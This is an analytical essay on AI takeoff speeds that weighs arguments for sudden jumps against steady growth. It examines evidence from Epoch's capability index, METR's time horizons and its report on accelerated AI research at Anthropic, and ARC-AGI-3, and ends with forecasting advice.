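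Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or build technology, so simple changes could have made them much better at both. But AI developers try to make their systems as useful as possible at every stage, so they are unlikely to miss such easy improvements.

Yudkowsky thinks this misses the main lesson. Evolution selected early humans for tasks such as making hand axes and outwitting one another, yet the same brains could later design nuclear power plants. He concludes that a small change in design can produce abilities that apply to a huge range of new tasks. AI researchers might find a similar change, whatever they are optimising for.

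AI Impacts adds that humans may owe their success less to individual intelligence than to language and sharing knowledge within groups. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo criticised Christiano's answer on evolution but moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. That small shift seems about right, because human evolution shows that a sudden gain in general ability is possible, but a single case is weak evidence of how likely such a gain is in a field where people choose what to optimise.

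Christiano and Yudkowsky also struggled to find near-term predictions that would settle their disagreement. Christiano expected steady growth to continue, and Yudkowsky expected the same until shortly before a catastrophe. Smooth progress so far is therefore only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view.

### AI Impacts' review of eleven arguments

AI Impacts reviewed eleven arguments for a jump around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. It found none convincing, though it considered the question open. Several of the arguments were based on features of software, and others on evolution, brain size and AI-driven feedback.

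One argument for a jump is that developers could copy the first AGI cheaply and run it on many computers at once. AI Impacts replied that this is true of all software. Copying can magnify a jump that has already happened, but it doesn't cause one. A new audio player, for example, can spread to millions of computers, but on each one it replaces a player that was only slightly worse.

Another argument was that intelligence might depend on one simple algorithm that researchers have yet to find. AI Impacts answered that people have invented many simple things, few of which caused jumps. It replied similarly to the idea that the first AGI would introduce some valuable new ability at a high level. If the ability were important, the jump should also appear in a broader measure with an existing record, such as how well people can turn resources into profit.

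The argument from uneven skills is stronger than AI Impacts acknowledged. To replace a human driver, a car must be good enough at every part of driving, and by then it may be far better than humans at some of them, such as noticing bicycles. AI Impacts objected that one system often replaces another without a large jump, and that people can usually combine a partial system with human skills, as drivers do with computer navigation. It said it would reconsider if it had missed a trend of such jumps elsewhere. It later found two clear examples, the Atlantic flight and the intercontinental missile.

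AI Impacts wrote the review before finishing its historical research, when it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years. The review described the chance of a large jump in any technology as extremely low. The finished study found many more jumps. Even allowing for how AI Impacts chose its trends, the starting probability of a large jump should be somewhat higher than the review assumed, but the review's criticisms of most of the individual arguments still hold.

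### Whether AI is still early

AI research is about 70 years old, so a jump now would not come early in the life of the field. The main arguments on each side rely on other senses of "early".

| Argument | Sense of "early" | Where AI stands |
|---|---|---|
| A slightly worse version comes first | Before the technology is economically important | No longer clearly early, because companies already rely on AI |
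| Optimisation and investment | Before the technology attracts much money | Late, because AI is heavily funded |
| Precursors that change little | When a method first crosses a threshold | Early, if an important threshold is still ahead |
| Human evolution | When general intelligence first appears | Early, if today's AI lacks the relevant kind of generality |

Investors can change how much work goes into a field, but they can't remove a physical threshold. AI can therefore be late in its S-curve when judged by the work going into it, but early if it still has an important threshold to cross. The history of other technologies doesn't show whether it does.

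### AI that does AI research

The argument from feedback is that progress will accelerate late in AI's development, once AI is good enough to do much of the research that improves it. This is the reverse of the usual claim about S-curves. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, another Astral Codex Ten essay, describes a gradual version, in which early coding assistants speed up research a little and later systems do most of it.

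Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied with another comparison to a nuclear reactor. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the last, the reaction dies out, but at 1.001 times it grows without limit. After 10,000 generations, the first reaction has almost disappeared and the second has grown about 22,000-fold.

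The comparison shows how a tiny change can matter, but not how quickly. If each generation is 1.001 times the size of the last, doubling takes 693 generations. That takes 0.7 seconds if a generation lasts a thousandth of a second, but about 173 years if it lasts three months, as some large AI training runs do. AI would have to go well past the threshold, or improve through much shorter cycles, for the change to be abrupt.

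Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate how close AI is to such a threshold. They asked when progress would keep accelerating without any more human researchers or computing power, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Their condition can be written as

r × e × c > 1

Here r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithms are more efficient when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. The second term, e, is the proportional increase in research productivity from a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests. The third, c, is the number of index points gained each time algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7.

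Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, and c at 6.5. So e has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Doubling efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points. Each further improvement is harder to find, so this gain must also double research productivity to maintain the pace of progress. If each point raised productivity by 15%, it would nearly double, but their rough estimate is 9% per point, which raises it by only about half. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough, though it appears to be getting stronger.

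This conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. The 9% comes from reported gains in engineers' productivity, which are hard to interpret. The threshold is also very sensitive to r. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If that estimate is right and the other values stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7%, which AI has already passed. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, r is lower and the threshold is higher.

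Even if AI passed the threshold, the acceleration might not last. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times more efficient would nearly double overall efficiency, but improving it further would add almost nothing. AI might also become much better at improving algorithms without becoming equally good at other work. World output, which Christiano uses in his test, could then stay close to its trend even during rapid progress in AI research.

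Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion, in which years of AI progress happen within months or less, is plausible enough to warrant urgent preparation. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They focus on software because developers can use a better model for research almost immediately, while new chips and factories take years.

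They cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the return to research effort, a quantity closely related to r. Fully automated research would accelerate for as long as this return stayed above 1. If the estimates are right and there are no other bottlenecks, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. A full year at that pace would put AI nine years ahead of its old trend, just short of AI Impacts' minimum for a discontinuity. So the feedback argument is mainly about a change in growth rate, which could be enormously important even if no single advance counted as a jump.

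Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on bottlenecks is mixed. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if larger models require proportionally larger experiments. Training can also take three months or more, though developers can improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch. They say productivity gains are probably approaching the level needed for an explosion but have not yet reached it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this claim, so it is not independent confirmation.

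A later paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how efficiently it does them. Greater efficiency alone eventually stops speeding up research, because the remaining human tasks limit the overall pace. If people still have to do 10% of the work at their usual speed, even an infinitely fast AI can make research only ten times faster, and if they have to do 1%, the limit is 100 times.

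Research could be several times faster well before full automation, as Christiano expects, and automating the last few tasks could still matter more than automating all the others, as Yudkowsky's argument suggests. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, however, researchers have no agreed way to measure how much of AI research is already automated.

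## Testing a claim that a field is entering a sudden jump

New measurements entered the debate about automated research in November 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded that an intelligence explosion would apparently happen in 2027 after all, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

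To test such a claim, a forecaster should first choose one measure and check where its past values came from. They should then work out how many years the claimed gain would have taken at the old rate, and whether the measure jumped once or its rate of progress changed. A surge in spending, a threshold or a change in the test might explain either. The forecaster should also ask how likely a jump was before anyone claimed one, and decide in advance which new observation would distinguish between the remaining explanations.

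### How far a claim should move the odds

AI Impacts' trends averaged about a 0.1% chance of a large robust jump per year, and Sempere estimated about 1% for technologies that have a big jump at some point. Take the higher figure, and suppose that prominent people claim a jump in 80% of the years that have one and in 10% of the years that don't. The probability that a claim is right is then

P(jump | claim) = (0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 7.5%

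In 1,000 such years, there would be 10 jumps, 8 of them announced, and 99 false alarms. A claim therefore raises the probability of a jump more than sevenfold, but the claim is still probably wrong.

The probability depends mostly on how often people raise false alarms. If they recognised every jump instead of 80% of them, it would rise only to 9.2%. If they raised false alarms in 2% of ordinary years instead of 10%, it would rise to 29%. In a fashionable field where someone announces a breakthrough in half of all ordinary years, it would fall to 1.6%. If we started from AI Impacts' 0.1% instead of 1% and kept the original assumptions about claims, it would be 0.8%.

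Several people making the same claim may add little evidence beyond the first claim. In the weeks around METR's report, Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, all gave urgent warnings. Mother Jones calls the report the most influential new evidence behind the general alarm. Each claim in the example multiplies the odds of a jump by eight, so two independent claims would raise the probability to 39%. A second claim based on the same report as the first would raise it little further.

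The base rate of jumps matters most when the main evidence is someone's assertion, and good measurements can outweigh it. It covers only jumps, so a low chance of a jump doesn't make a lasting change in growth rate unlikely.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI maintains, is probably the longest consistent record of general AI ability. Epoch gives OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, a score of 150. On a separate page, it gives a score of 167 to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release on 3 September 2026.

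The record had grown by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch's later analysis gives 14 points a year since September 2024. AI Impacts' formula gives very different leads depending on which rate counts as the old trend:

| Starting point | Gain to Astra | Old yearly rate | Years of progress | Years elapsed | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
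| GPT-5, August 2025 | 17 points | 15 points | 1.13 | 1.07 | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 17 points | 14 points | 1.21 | 1.07 | 7 weeks |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 39.4 points | 8 points | 4.9 | 2.4 | 2.5 years |

Astra arrived slightly earlier than the recent trend predicted. By September 2026, AI was about two and a half years ahead of the trend from before April 2024, well short of AI Impacts' ten-year minimum for a discontinuity.

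That lead also built up over several releases. The largest single step in Epoch's record came on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6, up from a previous best of 130 set twelve weeks earlier. At the trend rate of 8 points a year, that gain would have taken about ten months, so it added about seven months to the lead. Later releases added the rest.

OpenAI's o1-mini was one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, so its release resembles a new method entering an established record. Epoch fits separate lines to the best reasoning and non-reasoning models. In September 2024, the reasoning line was about 4.7 points higher, which is about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning models' pace of roughly 6 points a year. After this modest step, the record grew about twice as fast.

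The size of the lead also depends on which earlier models define the old trend. Extending Epoch's non-reasoning line to September 2026 gives a score of about 145, which would put Astra 3.4 years ahead instead of 2.5. The estimate of 8 points a year uses data back to December 2021, and Epoch warns that its pre-2023 scores are highly uncertain. But no reasonable choice among these figures gives a ten-year jump.

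A change in growth rate can eventually produce a ten-year lead without any jump. If the record rises 15 points a year instead of 8, it gains 0.875 years on the old trend every year, so the lead would reach ten years in about 2035. Under AI Impacts' method, the faster growth would have become the trend long before then.

Epoch's reasoning line can also be used as a forecast. On the day of Astra's release, the line was at 165.3, with a 90% prediction interval of 162.0 to 170.8, and Astra's score was well within that interval. For 1 January 2027, the line predicts about 170, with an interval of 166.2 to 176.4. If progress continues at 15 points a year from Astra's score, a new leading model on that date should score about 172. If the pace has doubled, it should score about 177, just above the interval. One model's score would be weak evidence, but by September 2027 the two paths would be 15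 points apart.

### The acceleration at Anthropic

METR's report used Anthropic's own version of this index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as estimating that the company's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After a year at that rate, Anthropic would have made almost two years of progress and be about 0.9 years ahead of its earlier trend, or 1.8 years ahead at the top of the interval. METR is therefore claiming a change in growth rate, though some readers took it as a sign of an imminent jump.

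The estimate varies with the method. Other reasonable methods gave 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and including models from all developers gave 1.4 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models less to the tests than other developers do.

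Anthropic may also have been catching up. In Epoch AI's table, Anthropic's best model scored 150.0 in late November 2025, 3 points below the best model from any developer. By June 2026, its Claude Fable 5 led with 162.5. Over that period, Anthropic's best score rose at about 23 points a year, while the overall record rose at about 17. A company that is behind can copy or rediscover what its rivals have done, so its growth may slow once it leads.

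Aggregate growth can also speed up when no company's growth does, because the faster-growing companies become a larger share of the total. The same bend appears when one method overtakes another. Todd describes this pattern in the revenue of leading AI companies in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Their combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If a company growing 3.5-fold a year has 90% of the revenue and one growing tenfold has the rest, the total grows about 4.2-fold. When the two are equal in size, it grows almost 6.8-fold.

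Spending is harder to rule out as an explanation. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the acceleration. But Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Both findings can be true if the money went mostly to staff or experiments rather than larger training runs. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR reasoned that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted.

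METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its research. Outsiders can't properly check this figure because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect information that could help its competitors. Mother Jones reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

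The staff's own estimates don't settle the matter either. Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported in informal polls and interviews that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. If they were right, other parts of the research must have held progress back, because the models improved only about twice as fast. The staff may instead have overestimated the effect, which is easy to do with no comparison to the same work done without AI.

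The timing of public releases can also distort the test. METR's data included three recent models that Anthropic had not released. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. A forecaster who combined internal scores for recent years with public scores for earlier ones would see a false acceleration, because internal models appear months before their public equivalents. METR's comparison was fairer because it had internal scores for both periods. Outsiders who use only public scores may notice a real change late.

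An observer could tell these explanations apart by watching Anthropic's growth while it leads. If it was catching up, its growth should fall back towards the overall rate. If spending was responsible, growth should slow when spending does. If feedback from automated research was responsible, growth should keep speeding up even if spending and hiring don't. These predictions would be much easier to test if Anthropic published its research inputs along with its scores.

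### METR's time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human experts' working time, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. Models usually finish tasks much faster than people, so the horizon is not how long a model works on its own.

The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and might have sped up since 2024. In a revised version, Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) put the doubling time at about 196 days over the full series and 89 days since 2024. At the faster pace, the horizon would double 8.2 times in two years. The same growth would take 4.4 years at the slower pace, so the lead is about 2.4 years, close to the figure from Epoch's index. This estimate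 is probably a little low, because the 196-day average includes the faster recent years.

Claude Opus 4.6 illustrates how much the choice of trend matters. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of about three hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released 182 days later. That increase is two doublings, which take 392 days at the slower rate and 178 days at the faster one. Opus 4.6 was therefore seven months ahead of the slower trend but almost exactly on the faster one.

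But the measurement is too imprecise to settle even this. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. If GPT-5's three hours is taken as exact, that interval puts Opus 4.6 anywhere from more than a month behind the slower trend to 1.9 years ahead of it. Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so METR had too few failures to estimate an upper limit. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be real or a statistical artefact.

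Earlier estimates were also uncertain, by about a factor of two in each direction and by more for recent models, according to METR's note on the measure's limitations (2026). A factor of two is one doubling, which takes more than six months at the slower rate. METR's later correction reduced recent horizons by up to 20%, equivalent to at most about two months of progress. METR now considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so if a model jumped well past that point, the measure might not show by how much.

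The same proportional gain may represent different amounts of progress at different points on a scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were not much harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold gain.

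This matters for the change that METR dates to 2024. By Lee's figures, the horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024. Most of that tenfold rise lay in the flat part of Fithian's curve, so some of the apparent acceleration may come from the units. The later rise from 3 to 12 hours was outside the flat part. Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration in METR's series from October 2024, which is smaller than METR's own doubling times suggest.

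METR tried to extend the scale with a new set of tasks, and published the results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The set included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities continued to improve exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

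A new set of tasks makes it harder to compare old and new horizons. If the same model's estimate rises from 12 to 24 hours when the tasks change, the new tasks caused the doubling. The safest comparison uses models that METR has scored on both sets. METR's January revision had this problem on a smaller scale, because METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in the original series and had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks.

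Performance on real work may also follow a different trend. Naam compared benchmark-based forecasts with data OpenAI and Google published on their staff's use of AI. He estimates that AI could complete tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with an 80% success rate. Estimates based on METR's measure were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

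Some of this gap comes from differing definitions. METR's times come from generally skilled people, who may need up to ten times as long as a specialist working on a familiar project. A tenfold difference would still leave a three- or fourfold gap. Naam adjusted OpenAI's data for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, so his exact figures are uncertain. But a forecaster who cares about automated research should give real research tasks more weight than benchmark tasks, especially if the two trends continue to diverge.

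### ARC-AGI-3, a record only months old

The most dramatic recent gain was on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which AI systems play unfamiliar games without instructions. When the non-profit ARC Prize released it in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, both of which came out in April. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

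This is a 125-fold improvement in less than six months, but the record is too short to say how many years of progress it represents. ARC Prize's only major result in between was about 30% for Claude Opus 5 in late July. Astra was about three months ahead of a straight line drawn through the March and July scores. It was slightly behind a line drawn using the log-odds of success, which accounts for scores being capped at 100%. Two earlier scores are too few to tell which scale is right, and they are a poor basis for any yearly rate.

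ARC Prize also designs its tests to be difficult for current AI. It explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that its benchmarks must advance as AI does. Scores on a test that no model can yet pass will almost inevitably start flat. If models then learn to pass it, scores will rise steeply, whether or not the models' abilities have grown faster than before.

The test may also contain a threshold. A model has to explore a game, learn how it works, identify the goal, and plan a way to reach it. Suppose a model must complete all four steps, and each succeeds independently with the same probability. An overall score of 0.5% then corresponds to about 27% success on each step, and 62.7% corresponds to 89%. A roughly threefold improvement in each skill would raise the overall score 125-fold. The real games are more complicated, but the example shows how smooth progress in several skills can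 produce an abrupt rise in a combined score.

Part of a gain on this test can come from a change in settings. The same Astra model scored 99.9% with an adapter that OpenAI designed to preserve its hidden reasoning between steps (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). The standard setup carries forward only the notes that the model saves (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*). In July, OpenAI tripled an earlier model's score by changing two settings of this kind (OpenAI, 2026, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*).

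Comparing 0.5% with 99.9% would therefore mix improvements in the model with changes in the test. But a threefold effect is much smaller than a 125-fold gain, so most of the rise to 62.7% probably reflects better models. ARC Prize plans to publish results from both setups, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop said there was not yet enough evidence to call Astra AGI.

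The most informative next result would be the same models' scores on another unfamiliar test that has a record of older models' scores. A similar rise there would suggest a broad improvement. If Astra scored no higher than the trend in those older scores predicted, its gain on ARC-AGI-3 would probably be specific to this type of game.

### Why almost nothing in a fast field counts as a jump

One could object that this procedure makes it nearly impossible to find a jump in AI. At 15 points a year, ten years of progress on Epoch's index is 150 points, more than six times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. For METR's time horizon, ten years of progress is a gain of about 400,000-fold at the slower doubling time of 196 days, and over two trillion-fold at the faster one. Even the smaller gain would take a model from tasks that take a person 12 hours to tasks that take more than 2,000 working years.

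Growth that exactly follows the trend could still change the world abruptly. With a doubling time of 89 days, the horizon grows about 17-fold in a year, so a horizon of 12 hours would reach about five weeks of full-time work. An employer who reviewed the technology once a year might find that it had gone from helping with a day's work to completing a month-long project, even though growth had stayed on trend.

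The objection is right about the effects, but the measure still shows how well the past trend predicted the gain. If a field grows 17-fold every year, someone who knows the trend can predict the next 17-fold gain and prepare for it. If the same gain comes after decades of 2% annual growth, the trend gives almost no warning.

For fast fields, a forecaster can replace the ten-year minimum with a prediction interval. At the time of Astra's release, a score about 5.5 points above Epoch's trend would have been outside the 90% interval. That gap is less than five months of progress, so this test would catch advances far too small to count under AI Impacts' definition. About one new leading model in twenty should score above the interval by chance, so a forecaster who checks every release should expect some false alarms.

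To measure how abrupt progress is for the people affected, a separate calculation compares its speed with the time they need to respond. In the two years a government might need to pass a law, AI's time horizon would grow about 13-fold at the slower rate and almost 300-fold at the faster one. By this standard, the change in AI's growth rate since 2024 made progress much more abrupt for lawmakers, although the change was not a jump.

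Yudkowsky's complaint that such trends are little help in predicting which abilities will appear applies to both calculations. Forecasters should therefore also track what still prevents a particular use, such as the poor research judgement METR found in November.

### What to do under each reading

How forecasters should respond depends on whether the change is a single step or a new growth rate. Mistaking a single step for a new growth rate produces forecasts that rise too fast, while the opposite mistake produces forecasts that are soon too low.

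| Reading | What later results should show | What a forecaster should do |
|---|---|---|
| Single jump | A higher level, then growth at the old rate | Start from the new level, keep the old rate and widen the interval |
| Lasting faster growth | A steadily growing lead over the old trend | Use the new rate and review the forecast more often |
| Growth that keeps accelerating | A rising growth rate without a matching rise in spending | Add a much faster scenario and prepare for it early |
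| Catching up, or a surge in spending | Slower growth after the company takes the lead or spending levels off | Return towards the overall or long-run rate |
| A changed test | Similar gains for older models under the new conditions | Rescore the older models before changing the forecast |

A forecaster who finds a threshold, such as the speed a rocket needed to cross the Atlantic, should separately estimate when models will meet it and how large their advantage will be by then.

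For AI, the evidence for faster growth since 2024 is strong. Both Epoch's index and METR's horizons show it, although both depend partly on short technical tasks. The evidence for a further acceleration since October 2025 is weaker, because it comes mainly from one company's partly redacted data, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers. None of the three records shows a ten-year jump, and ARC-AGI-3 can't be used to test for one.

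A reasonable central forecast is therefore continued fast progress, at about 15 index points a year. Starting from Astra's 167, that gives about 182 in September 2027. If the pace doubled, the score would be about 197, which is an extra year of progress at the current rate compared with the central forecast. A plan for 2027 should work at either level, since the current data don't exclude the faster path.

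The forecast interval should also be wider than the one from the recent fit. METR's faster growth rate is based on about one year of data. Under Farmer and Lafond's formula, a forecast that extends as far ahead as its record goes back has about twice the squared error that future noise alone would cause. Forecasters who extend the new rate by five years therefore have little basis for a narrow interval, even if they are right about the current rate.

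Forecasters should review their forecasts after a fixed amount of progress rather than a fixed time. Someone who reviewed AI forecasts once a year when the index grew by 8 points a year would now need to review them about every six months to see the same amount of change between reviews. If growth reached 30 points a year, they would need to do so about every three months. Forecasters can also name events in advance that would trigger a review, such as a score outside Epoch's interval or the first AI-designed test that METR's staff consider useful.

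Some preparations take longer than that. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, advises having a plan that can cope with extremely rapid progress in 2027 but doesn't fail if progress takes longer. This is sensible even for someone who gives the fastest scenario a low probability. An organisation that needs a year to secure its systems can't wait for two more model releases to confirm that growth has doubled, but one that can change course in a month can wait for better evidence.
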